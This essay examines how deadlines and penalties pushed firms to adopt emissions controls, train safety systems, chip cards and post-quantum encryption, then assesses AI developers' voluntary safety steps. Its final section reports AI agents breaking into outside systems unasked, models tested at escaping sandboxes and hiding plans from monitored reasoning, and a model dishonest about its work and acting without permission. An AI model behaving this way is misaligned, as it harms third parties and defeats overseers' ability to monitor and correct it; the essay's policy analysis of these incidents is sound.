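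In 1977 Congress postponed the hydrocarbon standard again, until 1980, and the other two until 1981, and weakened the nitrogen oxide limit from 0.4 to 1.0 grams per mile (Lee, Hounshell and Veloso, *Innovation and Technology Policy*, 2007). A more advanced converter that dealt with all three pollutants arrived in 1981 (National Academies, *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions*, 2006). The final standards were therefore five or six years late.

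The deadline still seems to have made the companies act faster. In 1967 the health secretary had told Congress that pollution control technology "tended to meander along" until regulation sped it up. After 1970, companies built converter factories before they had settled the final design. Jacobsen, Sallee and colleagues found in *Regulating Untaxable Externalities* that new American vehicles' emissions per mile had fallen by more than 99% since standards began in 1967. Postponement didn't make the standards useless, but the companies' record makes their predictions hard to trust. Outsiders can't tell whether General Motors changed its mind about converters because the technology improved or because it had exaggerated the difficulty.

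*Implementing technology-forcing policies* (Gerard and Lave, 2005) examines how the 1970 law led to these controls. An earlier paper by Gerard and Lave, described by Lee and colleagues, compared the controls with car safety. In 1970 the federal road safety agency ordered the same companies to fit front seats, by July 1973, with restraints that worked without any action by the driver, which in practice meant airbags. The agency later changed course several times, and airbags took much longer to become standard than converters did. Gerard and Lave argued that the safety agency's deadlines were less credible because it could postpone them itself, whereas delaying the EPA's deadlines took an Act of Congress.

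This fits Kleit's model, in which firms do less early work when relief is more likely. But Lee and colleagues object that this argument depends on the two technologies having been equally ready. Companies had demonstrated both by the mid-1970s, but a demonstration doesn't show that car makers and their suppliers can produce a system reliably. With only two cases, it's hard to tell how much of the difference came from the power to postpone.

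### Positive train control

In September 2008, a commuter train passed a red signal at Chatsworth in Los Angeles and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. A month later, Congress ordered railroads to install positive train control by the end of 2015. The system, which slows or stops a train if the driver doesn't, is meant to prevent collisions, derailments caused by speeding, and trains entering work zones or passing through wrongly set switches.

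Railroads had little financial reason to install positive train control on their own. The government's analysis of the rule put the cost at roughly $10 billion to $13 billion over twenty years, about twenty times the estimated safety benefit. On those figures, the system would cost society as a whole more than it was worth, at least if the only gain was fewer accidents. Congress had already required it after a crash that killed 25 people. The law was a hard test of whether a deadline could work, because the firms expected to lose money by obeying it.

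It was also hard for a railroad to finish the work alone, because trains from one railroad often run on another's tracks, and their onboard equipment has to work with what the other company has installed. According to GAO's *Positive Train Control*, a 2015 review, 20 of 29 railroads expected to finish one to five years late, and three others couldn't give a date. Only five expected to have the system working on their own tracks by the deadline, and even they might not be able to use it fully if other railroads' trains weren't ready.

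That autumn, several railroads warned that they would stop carrying passengers and some dangerous chemicals in the new year if the deadline didn't change, because running those trains would break the law. In October 2015 Congress moved the deadline to the end of 2018. In the car case, the court thought the government would never impose a shutdown. The railroads said they would shut down services themselves, and used that prospect to argue for more time. Four-fifths of the reviewed railroads expected to be late or couldn't give a date, so each could be fairly confident that it wouldn't face the penalty alone.

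The new law also allowed railroads that met stated conditions up to two more years, until the end of 2020. In early 2018 the system was operating on 45% of the track owned by freight railroads and 24% of that owned by passenger railroads, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Two-thirds of U.S. commuter railroads may not meet crash technology deadline*. At the end of March, the Federal Railroad Administration listed twelve railroads as most at risk of missing both the deadline and the conditions for an extension. About three months before the deadline, nine commuter railroads were still at risk of failing to qualify, the chairman told a hearing of the U.S. Senate (2018).

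At the end of June 2018, about half of the 40 railroads covered were still installing equipment, according to GAO's *Positive Train Control* (2018). Route Fifty's *Decade-Old Rail Safety Measure Will Take Longer to Implement* (2018) reported that only eight railroads, all commuter lines, expected to need no extension. By early October, only eight of 28 commuter railroads had begun testing the system on trains in regular service, a key condition for getting an extension, according to Progressive Railroading's *GAO* (2018).

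The Federal Railroad Administration could have helped more. GAO (2018) found that the agency monitored the commuter railroads and shared information with them, but hadn't concentrated on those most likely to fail. The agency also had no systematic way of telling railroads how to qualify for an extension, and the conditions for one can't do much to speed up work if the railroads don't understand them.

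Almost every railroad eventually got two more years. By the end of 2019, more than three-quarters were running advanced tests or had the system working on their own tracks, according to Progressive Railroading's *GAO* (2020). The industry finished in the last days of December 2020, just before the final deadline and five years after the original one.

The conditions probably helped, because a railroad that wanted more time had to show equipment and test results instead of explaining why it was late. The first deadline had no such conditions, and most railroads missed it by years. But by 2020 the railroads had also had twelve years to solve the technical problems, so many might have finished around then under an extension without conditions.

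The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates rail accidents, concluded that positive train control could have prevented a crash that killed three people in Washington State in December 2017 and another that killed two in South Carolina in February 2018. Both happened between the original 2015 deadline and the postponed one, so railroads that had met the original deadline might well have avoided them. The board reached the same conclusion about a derailment that killed eight people in Philadelphia in May 2015. Because that derailment happened before the original deadline, it shows the harm from setting a distant deadline more than the harm from postponing it.

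### Chip cards and the cost of fraud

Under the American card networks' liability shift of October 2015, a merchant who kept an old terminal could go on trading, but as a penalty had to bear the risk of paying for fraud committed with copied cards. A thief who copies a card's magnetic stripe can make a working duplicate, because the stripe always holds the same data. A chip produces a new code for each purchase, so a copy of an old code is useless.

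Suppose a new terminal costs $600. A jeweller who expects to lose $500 a month to counterfeit fraud recovers the cost in about five weeks. A café that expects to lose $10 a month needs five years, and may reasonably wait until its old terminal wears out. The rule therefore puts the most pressure on the merchants with the most fraud, as Shavell's model predicts for liability when firms know their own risks. As the jewellers upgrade, thieves with copied cards look for places that still accept the stripe, so the café's expected loss rises the longer it waits.

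According to Federal Reserve data, chips authenticated about 2% of in-person card payments in 2015 and nearly a fifth in 2016. Over the same period, in-person card fraud fell from about $3.7 billion to $2.9 billion. But fraud rose from $3.4 billion to nearly $4.6 billion in remote payments, which are mostly online and which the chip does not protect. Total card fraud therefore rose from about $7.1 billion to $7.5 billion.

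Criminals probably moved online partly because shops had become harder targets, although the growth of online shopping would have brought some extra fraud anyway. The figures also can't separate the effect of the liability shift from that of the new cards, which banks were sending out at the same time. They do suggest that the deadline worked on the fault it covered. Merchants had no duty to reduce fraud in general, and terminals in shops don't prevent fraud on websites.

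The networks gave petrol stations longer. Replacing the card reader in a fuel pump costs far more than replacing a terminal on a counter, and may require a new pump. The networks set October 2017 as the deadline for pumps, then moved it to October 2020 and finally to April 2021. During the delay, banks kept paying for most of the fraud from counterfeit cards used at pumps, and thieves had a good reason to use them there. Although the networks are private companies, they responded to a large group of unprepared firms much as Congress did, by postponing the deadline.

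### A smaller penalty that firms believe in

Gerard and Lave's reasoning implies that the card networks should have had the least credible deadline of the three, because they could move it without asking anyone. They postponed it for petrol stations but kept it for ordinary shops, even though most were not ready. They could keep it because a shop that missed the date lost a little money but could stay open, whereas enforcing the original dates for cars and trains would have taken products or services away from the public.

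Technical readiness also mattered. Other countries had used chip cards for years, so American merchants were mainly deciding whether the equipment was worth its price. Catalytic converters worked on test cars in 1973, but nobody had made millions of them. Railroads in 2015 still had to get their systems working on one another's tracks. The hope of postponement therefore doesn't explain all of the delay in those two industries, and penalties could not have made the equipment ready immediately.

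Still, whether firms expect to pay a penalty can matter more than its size. In the waiting example, a firm that puts the chance of postponement at 80% expects to gain $4 million by waiting, despite the threatened $60 million loss. Suppose the authority instead charges $2 million for each month of lateness, and waiting would make the firm a year late. Waiting would still save it $20 million but cost $24 million in charges, so it would start now. Those charges total less than half the threatened loss, but the authority can collect them without shutting anything down, even if every firm is late.

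Federal law allowed fines for each day a railroad missed the deadline, but Congress removed that prospect when it postponed the deadline for everyone. It could instead have imposed a moderate monthly charge during the extension, so that railroads saved money by finishing early. The amount would have been hard to choose. The card networks didn't have to choose one, because every counterfeit purchase already had a dollar amount. A legislature would have to put a dollar value on a month without automatic brakes, and a railroad with thin finances, such as a publicly funded commuter line, might have to pay the charge out of the money it needed for the work.

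## Replacing encryption before quantum computers can break it

Firms that have to replace their encryption don't know when a quantum computer will be able to break it, whereas car makers, railroads and merchants knew what date they had to meet. Governments have set dates for replacing the encryption, mostly between 2030 and 2035, and a few large suppliers have chosen earlier ones.

### What the machine would break

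Most secure connections begin with public-key cryptography. It lets two computers agree on a secret key for encrypting their messages and check digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or issued a software update. Both uses rely on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in any useful time. A large enough quantum computer, which calculates with quantum states called qubits, could solve them. Its owner could then read other people's messages and pass off malicious software as a genuine update.

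Nobody has publicly shown a quantum computer that can break today's encryption, but an attacker can record encrypted data now and read it once such a machine exists. Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025), a progress report from a company that carries much of the world's web traffic, calls this tactic "harvest now, decrypt later". Upgrading the encryption later won't protect data that an attacker has already recorded.

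Firms have had a standard repair since August 2024, when the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its first three standards for post-quantum cryptography. These methods run on ordinary computers but should withstand attacks from quantum ones. Firms can test whether the methods work with their other systems, but they can't test them against a quantum computer powerful enough to break current encryption, because none exists yet.

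The firm may also bear little of the damage. If someone copies a hospital's records in 2026 and reads them in 2038, the hospital may never find out, and its patients would suffer most of the harm.

### Mosca's inequality

The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed the timing problem as an inequality. Let *x* be the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* the number of years the replacement will take, and *z* the number of years until the machine arrives. Some data will be exposed too early if

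*x* + *y* > *z*

Suppose a firm's data must stay secret for 10 years, replacing its encryption takes 8 years, and a quantum computer that can break the old encryption arrives in 15. Data encrypted the old way in year 8 must stay secret until year 18, three years after the computer arrives. The firm should have finished the replacement by year 5, so it is three years late. If a manager compared only the 8 years of work with the 15 years available, they would wrongly think the firm had seven years to spare.

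Eight years may be optimistic, since NIST notes that earlier changes of encryption took 10 to 20 years, according to Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026). If this change took 15 years, the firm would finish ten years late.

Signatures usually allow more time, because an attacker can't forge one until a capable quantum computer exists. A firm that replaces them just before then is safe, so *x* is effectively zero. The exception is equipment with a signature check built into its hardware. The US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that such checks are especially hard to update, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. For these devices, *x* is the number of years they stay in use.

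Firms can't safely wait for a sign that quantum computers are close to breaking encryption. Cloudflare noted in 2025 that the largest number a quantum computer had factored without cheating was 15. Yet even conservative estimates left less than three years between the day quantum computers overtake ordinary ones at factoring and the day they break encryption in real use. Payment cards began failing about three years before 2000, which gave many firms enough time to finish their Year 2000 repairs, but the same warning would be far too short for an encryption replacement that takes ten years.

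### Estimates of the machine's arrival

Recent research has brought closer the date when quantum computers are expected to break today's encryption, mostly without any new machine. Researchers had thought that breaking RSA-2048, a common type of public-key encryption, would take about 20 million qubits. In June 2025 Craig Gidney showed that better software could reduce this to under a million. By Cloudflare's admittedly rough calculation, this moved the expected date from 2052 to 2045, assuming the number of qubits in a machine doubles every year and a half.

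Cloudflare (2026) describes two more announcements, both made on the same day in spring 2026. Google said it had greatly improved the method for breaking elliptic-curve cryptography, another common type. A company called Oratomic estimated that 10,000 qubits could break one widely used version of it. Oratomic assumed a different kind of hardware, so its figure isn't directly comparable with Gidney's. Both companies withheld important details to avoid helping attackers, which makes their claims harder to check.

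Estimates of when quantum computers could break encryption still vary widely. Mondaq's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), a legal guide for American firms, puts mainstream estimates at five to twenty years. The firm in the example would be 13 years late if the true figure is five years, and would have two years to spare if it is twenty.

### Government dates and whom they bind

A US presidential memorandum of May 2022 directed federal agencies to remove as much of the risk from quantum computers as feasible by 2035. In June 2026 an executive order set earlier deadlines for their most important systems. These must use post-quantum methods for agreeing on keys by the end of 2030 and for digital signatures by the end of 2031, according to FedScoop's *Agencies have four months to finalize quantum-ready migration plans*. Other federal systems still have until 2035.

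NIST's final roadmap, published in October 2026, deprecates the old methods after 2030 and disallows them after 2035. An organisation may keep using a deprecated method if it assesses and accepts the risk, but may not use a disallowed one. These rules cover federal systems and generally don't bind private firms.

The NSA requires any new equipment bought for national security systems from 1 January 2027 to use algorithms on its approved list. This will affect private suppliers through their contracts. Officials also had until December 2026 to propose a rule for federal contractors more widely.

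European deadlines are mostly advisory. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) urges large organisations to have a migration plan by 2028 and to finish by 2035. Its chief executive said in an NCSC statement that they should complete the highest-priority work by 1 January 2031. According to *Mind the Gap*, a survey of national policies by Wickramasinghe, Li and colleagues (2026), the EU roadmap gives dates of 2030 and 2035 and is advisory for member states.

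Only some of these dates changed when the estimates did. The American order came about three months after the announcements by Google and Oratomic, but FedScoop gives another reason for the change: the 2022 memorandum predated NIST's standards. NIST and the NCSC kept their dates. Google and Cloudflare reacted more directly to the new research, and both chose 2029 for their own systems. In December 2026 Cloudflare moved its target again, to 2027, citing advances in AI and a new NSA warning, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cloudflare accelerates full shift to post-quantum encryption amid AI-driven cracking fears*.

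Mosca's inequality shows how much protection the official dates offer. If an agency stops using the old encryption methods at the end of 2030, data that must stay secret for ten years is safe only if a quantum computer that can break them arrives after 2040. If a system isn't switched until 2035, the computer must arrive after 2045. Ann Dunkin, a former chief information officer at the US Department of Energy, was referring to harvested data when she called the 2031 deadline "too late. Way too late." The 2030 date would be enough for data that must stay secret for only a year, unless the computer arrived before the end of 2031.

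### Browsers and network operators went first

Many websites pay a company like Cloudflare to run a network between them and their visitors and to set up the encrypted connections. In 2022, Cloudflare turned on post-quantum key agreement for every site it served, two years before the standards were final and without any law requiring it.

This had little effect at first because both ends of a connection have to support the new method, and presumably few browsers did. *Study of Post Quantum status of Widely Used Protocols* (2026) reports that in early 2024 only 2% of Cloudflare's connections using TLS 1.3, the latest version of the web's main security protocol, were post-quantum. The protected share of human traffic rose from 29% at the start of 2025 to 52% by early December (BetaNews' *Cloudflare report shows how AI bots, encryption, and growing attacks*), and Tom's Hardware put it at 73%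 a year later. These are Cloudflare's own figures, and they aren't entirely consistent. Cloudflare claimed over 65% in April 2026, but *Empirical Assessment of Post-Quantum Cryptography Adoption Status in TLS* (Haque, Vinberg et al., 2026) cites 57.3% from the company's public tracker.

Wickramasinghe and colleagues independently tested a million popular websites in July 2025, November 2025 and March 2026, connecting from 11 places around the world. Among the about 684,000 sites that completed a TLS 1.3 connection every time, the share that used a post-quantum method by default rose from 31% to 47% and then to 49%. The share of all websites is lower because many of the excluded sites don't support TLS 1.3, which the new methods require. The sites known to have switched make up about a third of the original million.

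Network operators and other hosting companies ran 94% of the sites that had switched, and Cloudflare and Fastly alone accounted for nearly 70%. More than three-quarters of sites had the new method when such a company managed their encryption, compared with fewer than a tenth when the owners seemed to manage it themselves. The study infers who manages each site from technical clues, but misclassification is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

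Adoption rose only two percentage points between November and March, which also suggests that it jumped when large suppliers switched all their customers over and slowed once the biggest suppliers had switched.

### Why the rest is slower

A central supplier can spread the cost over all its customers. Suppose a network operator spends $5 million, or $1 per site, to add the new method to 5 million websites, and can advertise the improvement to all its customers. An owner who would have to spend $2,000 on staff time to do the same work alone, and who expects to lose only $100 from harvested data, will wait. The difference in cost can explain why only the operator acts, even if both take the danger equally seriously.

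Wickramasinghe and colleagues found that the median difference in connection time between the new method and the old one was zero, although the new method added about a kilobyte of data in each direction per connection. Website owners who haven't switched therefore don't seem to be holding back to avoid a slower site. Access to free software hasn't been enough to make them switch either, since the OpenSSL library had included the new methods for almost a year by the last scan.

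Haque and colleagues at Bitsight tested servers directly, at 10,000 addresses for each of seven services. They found that 9.1% of web servers used a post-quantum method, as did fewer than 1% of mail and remote-access servers. About 17% of technology organisations had such a method on at least one web server, but almost no healthcare organisations or utilities did. By contrast, Wickramasinghe and colleagues found one on 51% of healthcare-related websites. The samples differ, but much of the gap probably comes from healthcare sites that use a network operator's encryption.

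A visit counted as protected may therefore be protected for only part of its journey. The visitor's connection to the network operator can use the new method while the operator's connection to the site's own server uses the old one. Tom's Hardware reported that only 18% of those servers supported post-quantum methods, while 73% of browser connections used them.

Email shows a similar gap. *Measuring Post-Quantum TLS Deployment Across UK Internet Sectors* (2026) found that, among 4,665 British organisations, 44.0% of the web services that responded supported the new methods but only 6.4% of the mail services did. SSH, which administrators use to log in to remote computers, has done much better than email, even without a network operator in the middle. *Empirical Study of Post-Quantum Cryptography Adoption Status in SSH Infrastructure* (2026) found that 45.2% of about 1.5 million servers listed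 a post-quantum method in February 2026. The most likely reason is that administrators get the new methods when they routinely upgrade their login software, in which case its developers acted as the central supplier.

The move to post-quantum signatures has barely started anywhere. *Measurement Study of Post-Quantum Readiness of Internet* (2026) found post-quantum key agreement at 49.3% of 32,011 domains but no post-quantum certificates (certificates are the signed documents that prove a website's identity). The British study and Wickramasinghe and colleagues didn't find any either. Cloudflare's new target for 2027 is for signatures.

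A firm may also worry that the new encryption will itself need replacing. In late November 2026 Anthropic said that an unreleased version of its Claude model had found a new approach to some of the mathematics behind two of NIST's standards. Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* reports that the method didn't break either standard in practice, and that cryptographers who reviewed it thought a practical attack was still very far off. Waiting would still be a poor response because, as Daniele Micciancio, a cryptographer at the University of California, San Diego, pointed out, firms that stopped switching would be left with older methods that are much easier for a quantum computer to break. In Wickramasinghe and colleagues' tests, every site that chose a post-quantum method by default combined it with an old one, so an attacker would have to break both.

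### The effect of the official dates so far

Government target dates do not seem to be driving the change. Wickramasinghe and colleagues found that, on average, 32.4% of sites had switched in places with target dates of 2030 or 2031, compared with 45.7% in places with later dates. The difference nearly disappears among similar sites. Where owners managed their own encryption, the figures were 9.6% and 8.4% respectively, and among sites on Cloudflare they were 93.5% and 94.1%. Countries therefore differed mainly in how many of their websites relied on large network operators.

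It is too early to conclude that the deadlines don't work. The last scan was in March 2026, before the American order and more than four years before the earliest deadlines. It covered public websites, while the strictest deadlines apply to sensitive government systems that outsiders often can't see. Such a scan also can't detect progress at an agency or firm that is still listing its systems and planning their replacement.

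Planning also appears to be behind. In October 2026 GAO reported that federal agencies hadn't prepared adequately, and that some of them, for example, hadn't fully identified their vulnerable systems, according to a second-hand account in The Vanguard USA's *NIST IR 8547 sets the timeline for retiring RSA*. Agencies may be hoping for an extension like the one the railroads received, but the only major change to the American deadlines so far has made them earlier. An extension would also be riskier than it was for the railroads, because postponing the deadline wouldn't delay the arrival of quantum computers that can break encryption.

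A better test will be possible around 2030. If by then federal agencies are well ahead in replacing encryption on the servers they run themselves, compared with similar servers at private firms without federal contracts, the mandate will be the most likely reason.

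## What AI developers have done on safety without being required to

Agencies and firms can plan around the official dates for replacing encryption, but AI developers mostly work to thresholds they set themselves. In their frontier safety frameworks, they name levels of capability, such as a certain skill at cyberattacks, and promise stronger safeguards for any model that reaches them.

This deadline is uncertain because nobody knows when a model will reach the next level. A developer brings its own deadline closer by training more capable models and can delay it by training them more slowly, whereas a bank can't delay the first powerful quantum computer. The developer also largely decides whether the deadline has arrived, because it tests its own models.

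### Thresholds that developers set and check

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies promised to write frontier AI safety policies. The United States still had no binding rules requiring them to keep this promise, according to Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares three of the policies. Developers typically planned to test a model during training, before release and afterwards. They also stated conditions under which they would halt development or release because their safeguards were insufficient.

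The tests should bring out everything a model can do, which takes effort. Suppose a framework requires stronger safeguards once a model can complete half of a set of hacking exercises. A model completes 45% in the first test, but the same model might complete 55% after another month of work on its instructions and tools. A developer that would rather not pay for the safeguards has little reason to do that work, and outsiders see only the 45% result.

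Developers can also rewrite the policies. As METR points out, they will learn more about the risks and how to test for them, which is a good reason to allow revisions. But a developer could also move a threshold because it was about to cross it, and outsiders may find it hard to tell which reason was behind a change.

Some of this work goes further than the law. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets new legal requirements. It said that its older Preparedness Framework remained the basis for managing the most serious risks and included practices that no current law requires. It also said that it will update the newer document as its processes and the rules change.

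### Whether a repair exists

Programmers in 1998 knew how to correct a two-digit year, but AI developers don't yet have an equivalent fix for a misaligned model, one that pursues goals they didn't intend. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm while it trains and tests models.

OpenAI tries to contain its frontier models. It trains them in restricted environments called sandboxes, on computer clusters that it has cut off from the internet. It also monitors what the models do and any plans that appear in their written reasoning.

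OpenAI tests its containment by having teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, escape the sandbox or contact agents they are meant to be isolated from. Nobody can yet test post-quantum encryption in a similar way. But OpenAI can only run the test with models it already has, and a more capable successor may find a way out that they missed. Monitoring may also get worse, since OpenAI has said that models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

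The company responds with several layers of protection, so that if one fails another can prevent the harm. If three layers each missed one dangerous action in ten, and did so independently, only one action in a thousand would get past all of them. But the failures may not be independent. A model that can work out how to leave its sandbox may also be good at keeping the plan out of its written reasoning, in which case well over one in a thousand dangerous actions would get through.

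OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) also argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases.

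In one post, OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could easily be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. Engineers can rely on the same physics for each new bridge, but a developer has much less reason to assume that its next model will behave like its last. Seven weeks later, OpenAI listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced. It seems unlikely that it had solved this problem in that time, so these are probably early versions.

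Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is hopeful that research will fix the problem if developers have more time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time couldn't deceive people or act on their own in any coherent way, so researchers couldn't have learned much about alignment from them. Today's models can do both, and he thinks that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

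The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei never explains why he believes Anthropic can build such systems safely, or why the company would notice if it couldn't. This seems fair. Amodei makes a good case that time is more useful now than it was in 2023, but that doesn't establish how much time the work needs.

### Scores for the promises of 2023

Researchers have systematically checked one set of promises. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as improving the testing of their systems and sharing information about risks. More companies joined later.

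In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) wrote a detailed rubric for the eight commitments and scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%. The average was 52% in the first version of the study and 54% in the published version. Companies did particularly badly on the commitment to protect model weights, averaging 17%. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who copied them could use the model without any of the developer's safeguards.

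A company with a low disclosure score may still guard its weights well and keep the details private because they could help a thief. Even so, security was probably weak at some companies. More than a year after the first version of the study, Anthropic decided it needed to strengthen the protection of its own weights before training its next model.

The scores also can't show whether the promises changed anything. A company that would have tested its models anyway gets the same points as one that started testing because of its promise. Benton Institute's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What’s changed?* found that companies were doing more to probe their models for flaws and watermark AI-generated content, but that it was unclear what the commitments had changed.

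A good score also gives little assurance against a new kind of failure. OpenAI had the highest score in 2025, but in July 2026 it had an incident that Amodei considers more severe than any other developer's. The companies had made their commitments three years before the incident, when, in Amodei's view, models could not yet behave this way.

### Pauses after something went wrong

In that incident, a large group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. In August, OpenAI paused some of its training, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also moved resources towards safety.

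In September OpenAI paused training of its latest models, its second pause in three months, after agents probed government websites in unexpected ways (KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*). The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* instead links the pause to a research model that got limited internet access through a configuration error. In both accounts, the pause followed an incident. Training resumed on 1 October, less than two weeks later, with the models disconnected from the internet.

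These pauses were self-remediation, since no law required them. OpenAI says the September pause had a "real competitive cost", but it hasn't published a figure. The pauses were also close to "fix on failure", which means repairing a system only after it fails. That approach seems to have worked for many small businesses in 2000 because their failures were small and easy to notice.

The failures of AI agents have been small so far, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as misaligned as OpenAI's but more capable could take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is one executive's guess, but if it is even roughly right, a developer that acts only after each incident will eventually act too late. A more hopeful reading is that the incidents of 2026 were useful early warnings, like the payment card failures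 that began in 1997, and that OpenAI did respond to them.

Anthropic had incidents too. On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, it announced that it had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that its models had broken into three organisations, according to the timeline in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Amodei attributed the incidents partly to imperfect filtering of faulty training environments, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reported that the company later tightened its testing rules and temporarily suspended some tests that gave models internet access.

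Google was slower to tell the public. It reported in September that one of its models had broken into three companies during a test in May, and only after the Wall Street Journal had asked. The four-month delay kept outside evaluators and rival developers from learning from the incident. During the Year 2000 repairs, companies kept quiet about faults because they feared lawsuits and embarrassment, and AI developers have the same reasons to keep quiet today.

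### A model that OpenAI did not release

On 28 September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, the model did worse than its predecessor in two respects in internal tests. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done, and it sometimes went ahead with a task without asking permission, using outside tools even where that might be unsafe. OpenAI said the cancellation was separate from the training pause.

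Here OpenAI found the fault before customers did, and gave up a release because of it. This is the best example of the company acting in advance. It is also a case where theory predicts a firm will act. Customers who pay for an assistant that lies about its work will complain or leave, so much of the damage would have fallen on OpenAI. In Tsoy's model of AI supply chains, competition raises safety for this reason. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the decision as part of the normal course of business, because the model wouldn't have been good for users.

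The decision is therefore weaker evidence about how developers treat dangers that would mostly hurt people other than the customer. The delay was also fairly short. OpenAI hoped to train new versions from the same base model, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, about seven weeks later.

Withholding a release doesn't remove every danger. No customer was using the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. In November, Axios spoke to more than two dozen people who knew about discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic, and Exame relayed its findings. Employees said some unreleased models were more capable than any on the market and harder to control in internal tests. One option under discussion was to keep future models inside the companies, but Anthropic told Axios that this wouldn't eliminate the risks.

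### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic's most recent step seems to be a clearer case of acting early. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that the company would begin pretraining its next model in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. Amodei said that the main purposes of the delay were to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, that no security incident had caused it, and that he would postpone the work further if necessary (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

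According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), the company said it had used the time to move dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to work such as safety and monitoring, and that more than 100 other employees were following. It said it had also fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems. Smaller-scale research continued, which Amodei acknowledged would make up for some of the lost time.

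Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If a developer is three months ahead, a six-week delay uses up half its lead. Sceptics have pointed out that it is hard to see what the delay cost Anthropic. The Tech Trenches post *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that Anthropic released new models on 22 September and 9 November, so it had new products to sell during the delay. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the day of the announcement, eleven days after they started trading. Index funds had to buy the stock that afternoon, so the rise isn't good evidence that investors liked the delay, but they evidently didn't regard it as a disaster.

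The same post raises the question of how anyone outside Anthropic could know that the delay happened, since only the company knew the original date. The best reason it gives to believe the claim is that Anthropic had told investors in October, in the filing for its stock market listing, that it had delayed pretraining a model by more than a month to protect its weights. The filing also warned that safety measures could slow Anthropic's progress relative to competitors. A company can face legal consequences for false statements in such a filing, which makes the claim more credible than it would be in an essay. During the Year 2000 repairs, older laws on company accounts gave auditors similar legal backing.

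Anthropic also held back a model called Mythos from February to June 2026. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that the delay probably lost the company a significant part of its several-month lead.

OpenAI and Anthropic took six costly actions in 2026. Three of them, OpenAI's two pauses and Anthropic's suspension of some tests, followed incidents at the company that acted. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of test results, and Anthropic says it postponed pretraining preemptively. The Mythos delay began months before any of these incidents became public. But both autumn decisions came after a summer of bad publicity for the whole industry, while calls for new restrictions were growing in Washington, so they don't show what the companies would have done under less pressure.

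### Fourteen days or ninety

Anthropic also announced that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research meant to make future models more capable. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better versions of themselves. Safety research is exempt, and Anthropic decides which research counts.

A wait like this sets a developer's research back by much less than the length of the wait, because its researchers can keep using the previous model. Suppose the new model would make their work 20% faster. During a 14-day wait, they would fall behind by 2.8 days' worth of work at the old speed, which they could make up in a little over two days with the new model. After a 90-day wait, they would need 15 days. The setback is larger if the new model is a bigger improvement, which is also when the wait is most useful.

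Amodei wants the law to require a period at least four times as long. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) contrasts the 14 days with the 60 to 90 that he recommends, and attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. The comparison isn't exact because, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, Amodei describes the 14 days as an experiment that Anthropic may extend, and the longer wait would apply to models much more capable than their predecessors. Still, firms rarely state both what they will do alone and what they think everyone should do.

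### Letting evaluators in

In September, Amodei proposed three steps for slowing down. Developers would admit outside evaluators, companies in democratic countries would coordinate, and governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to only the first without waiting for others. Infobae observed that this is a promise to let others watch, which doesn't slow anything down by itself.

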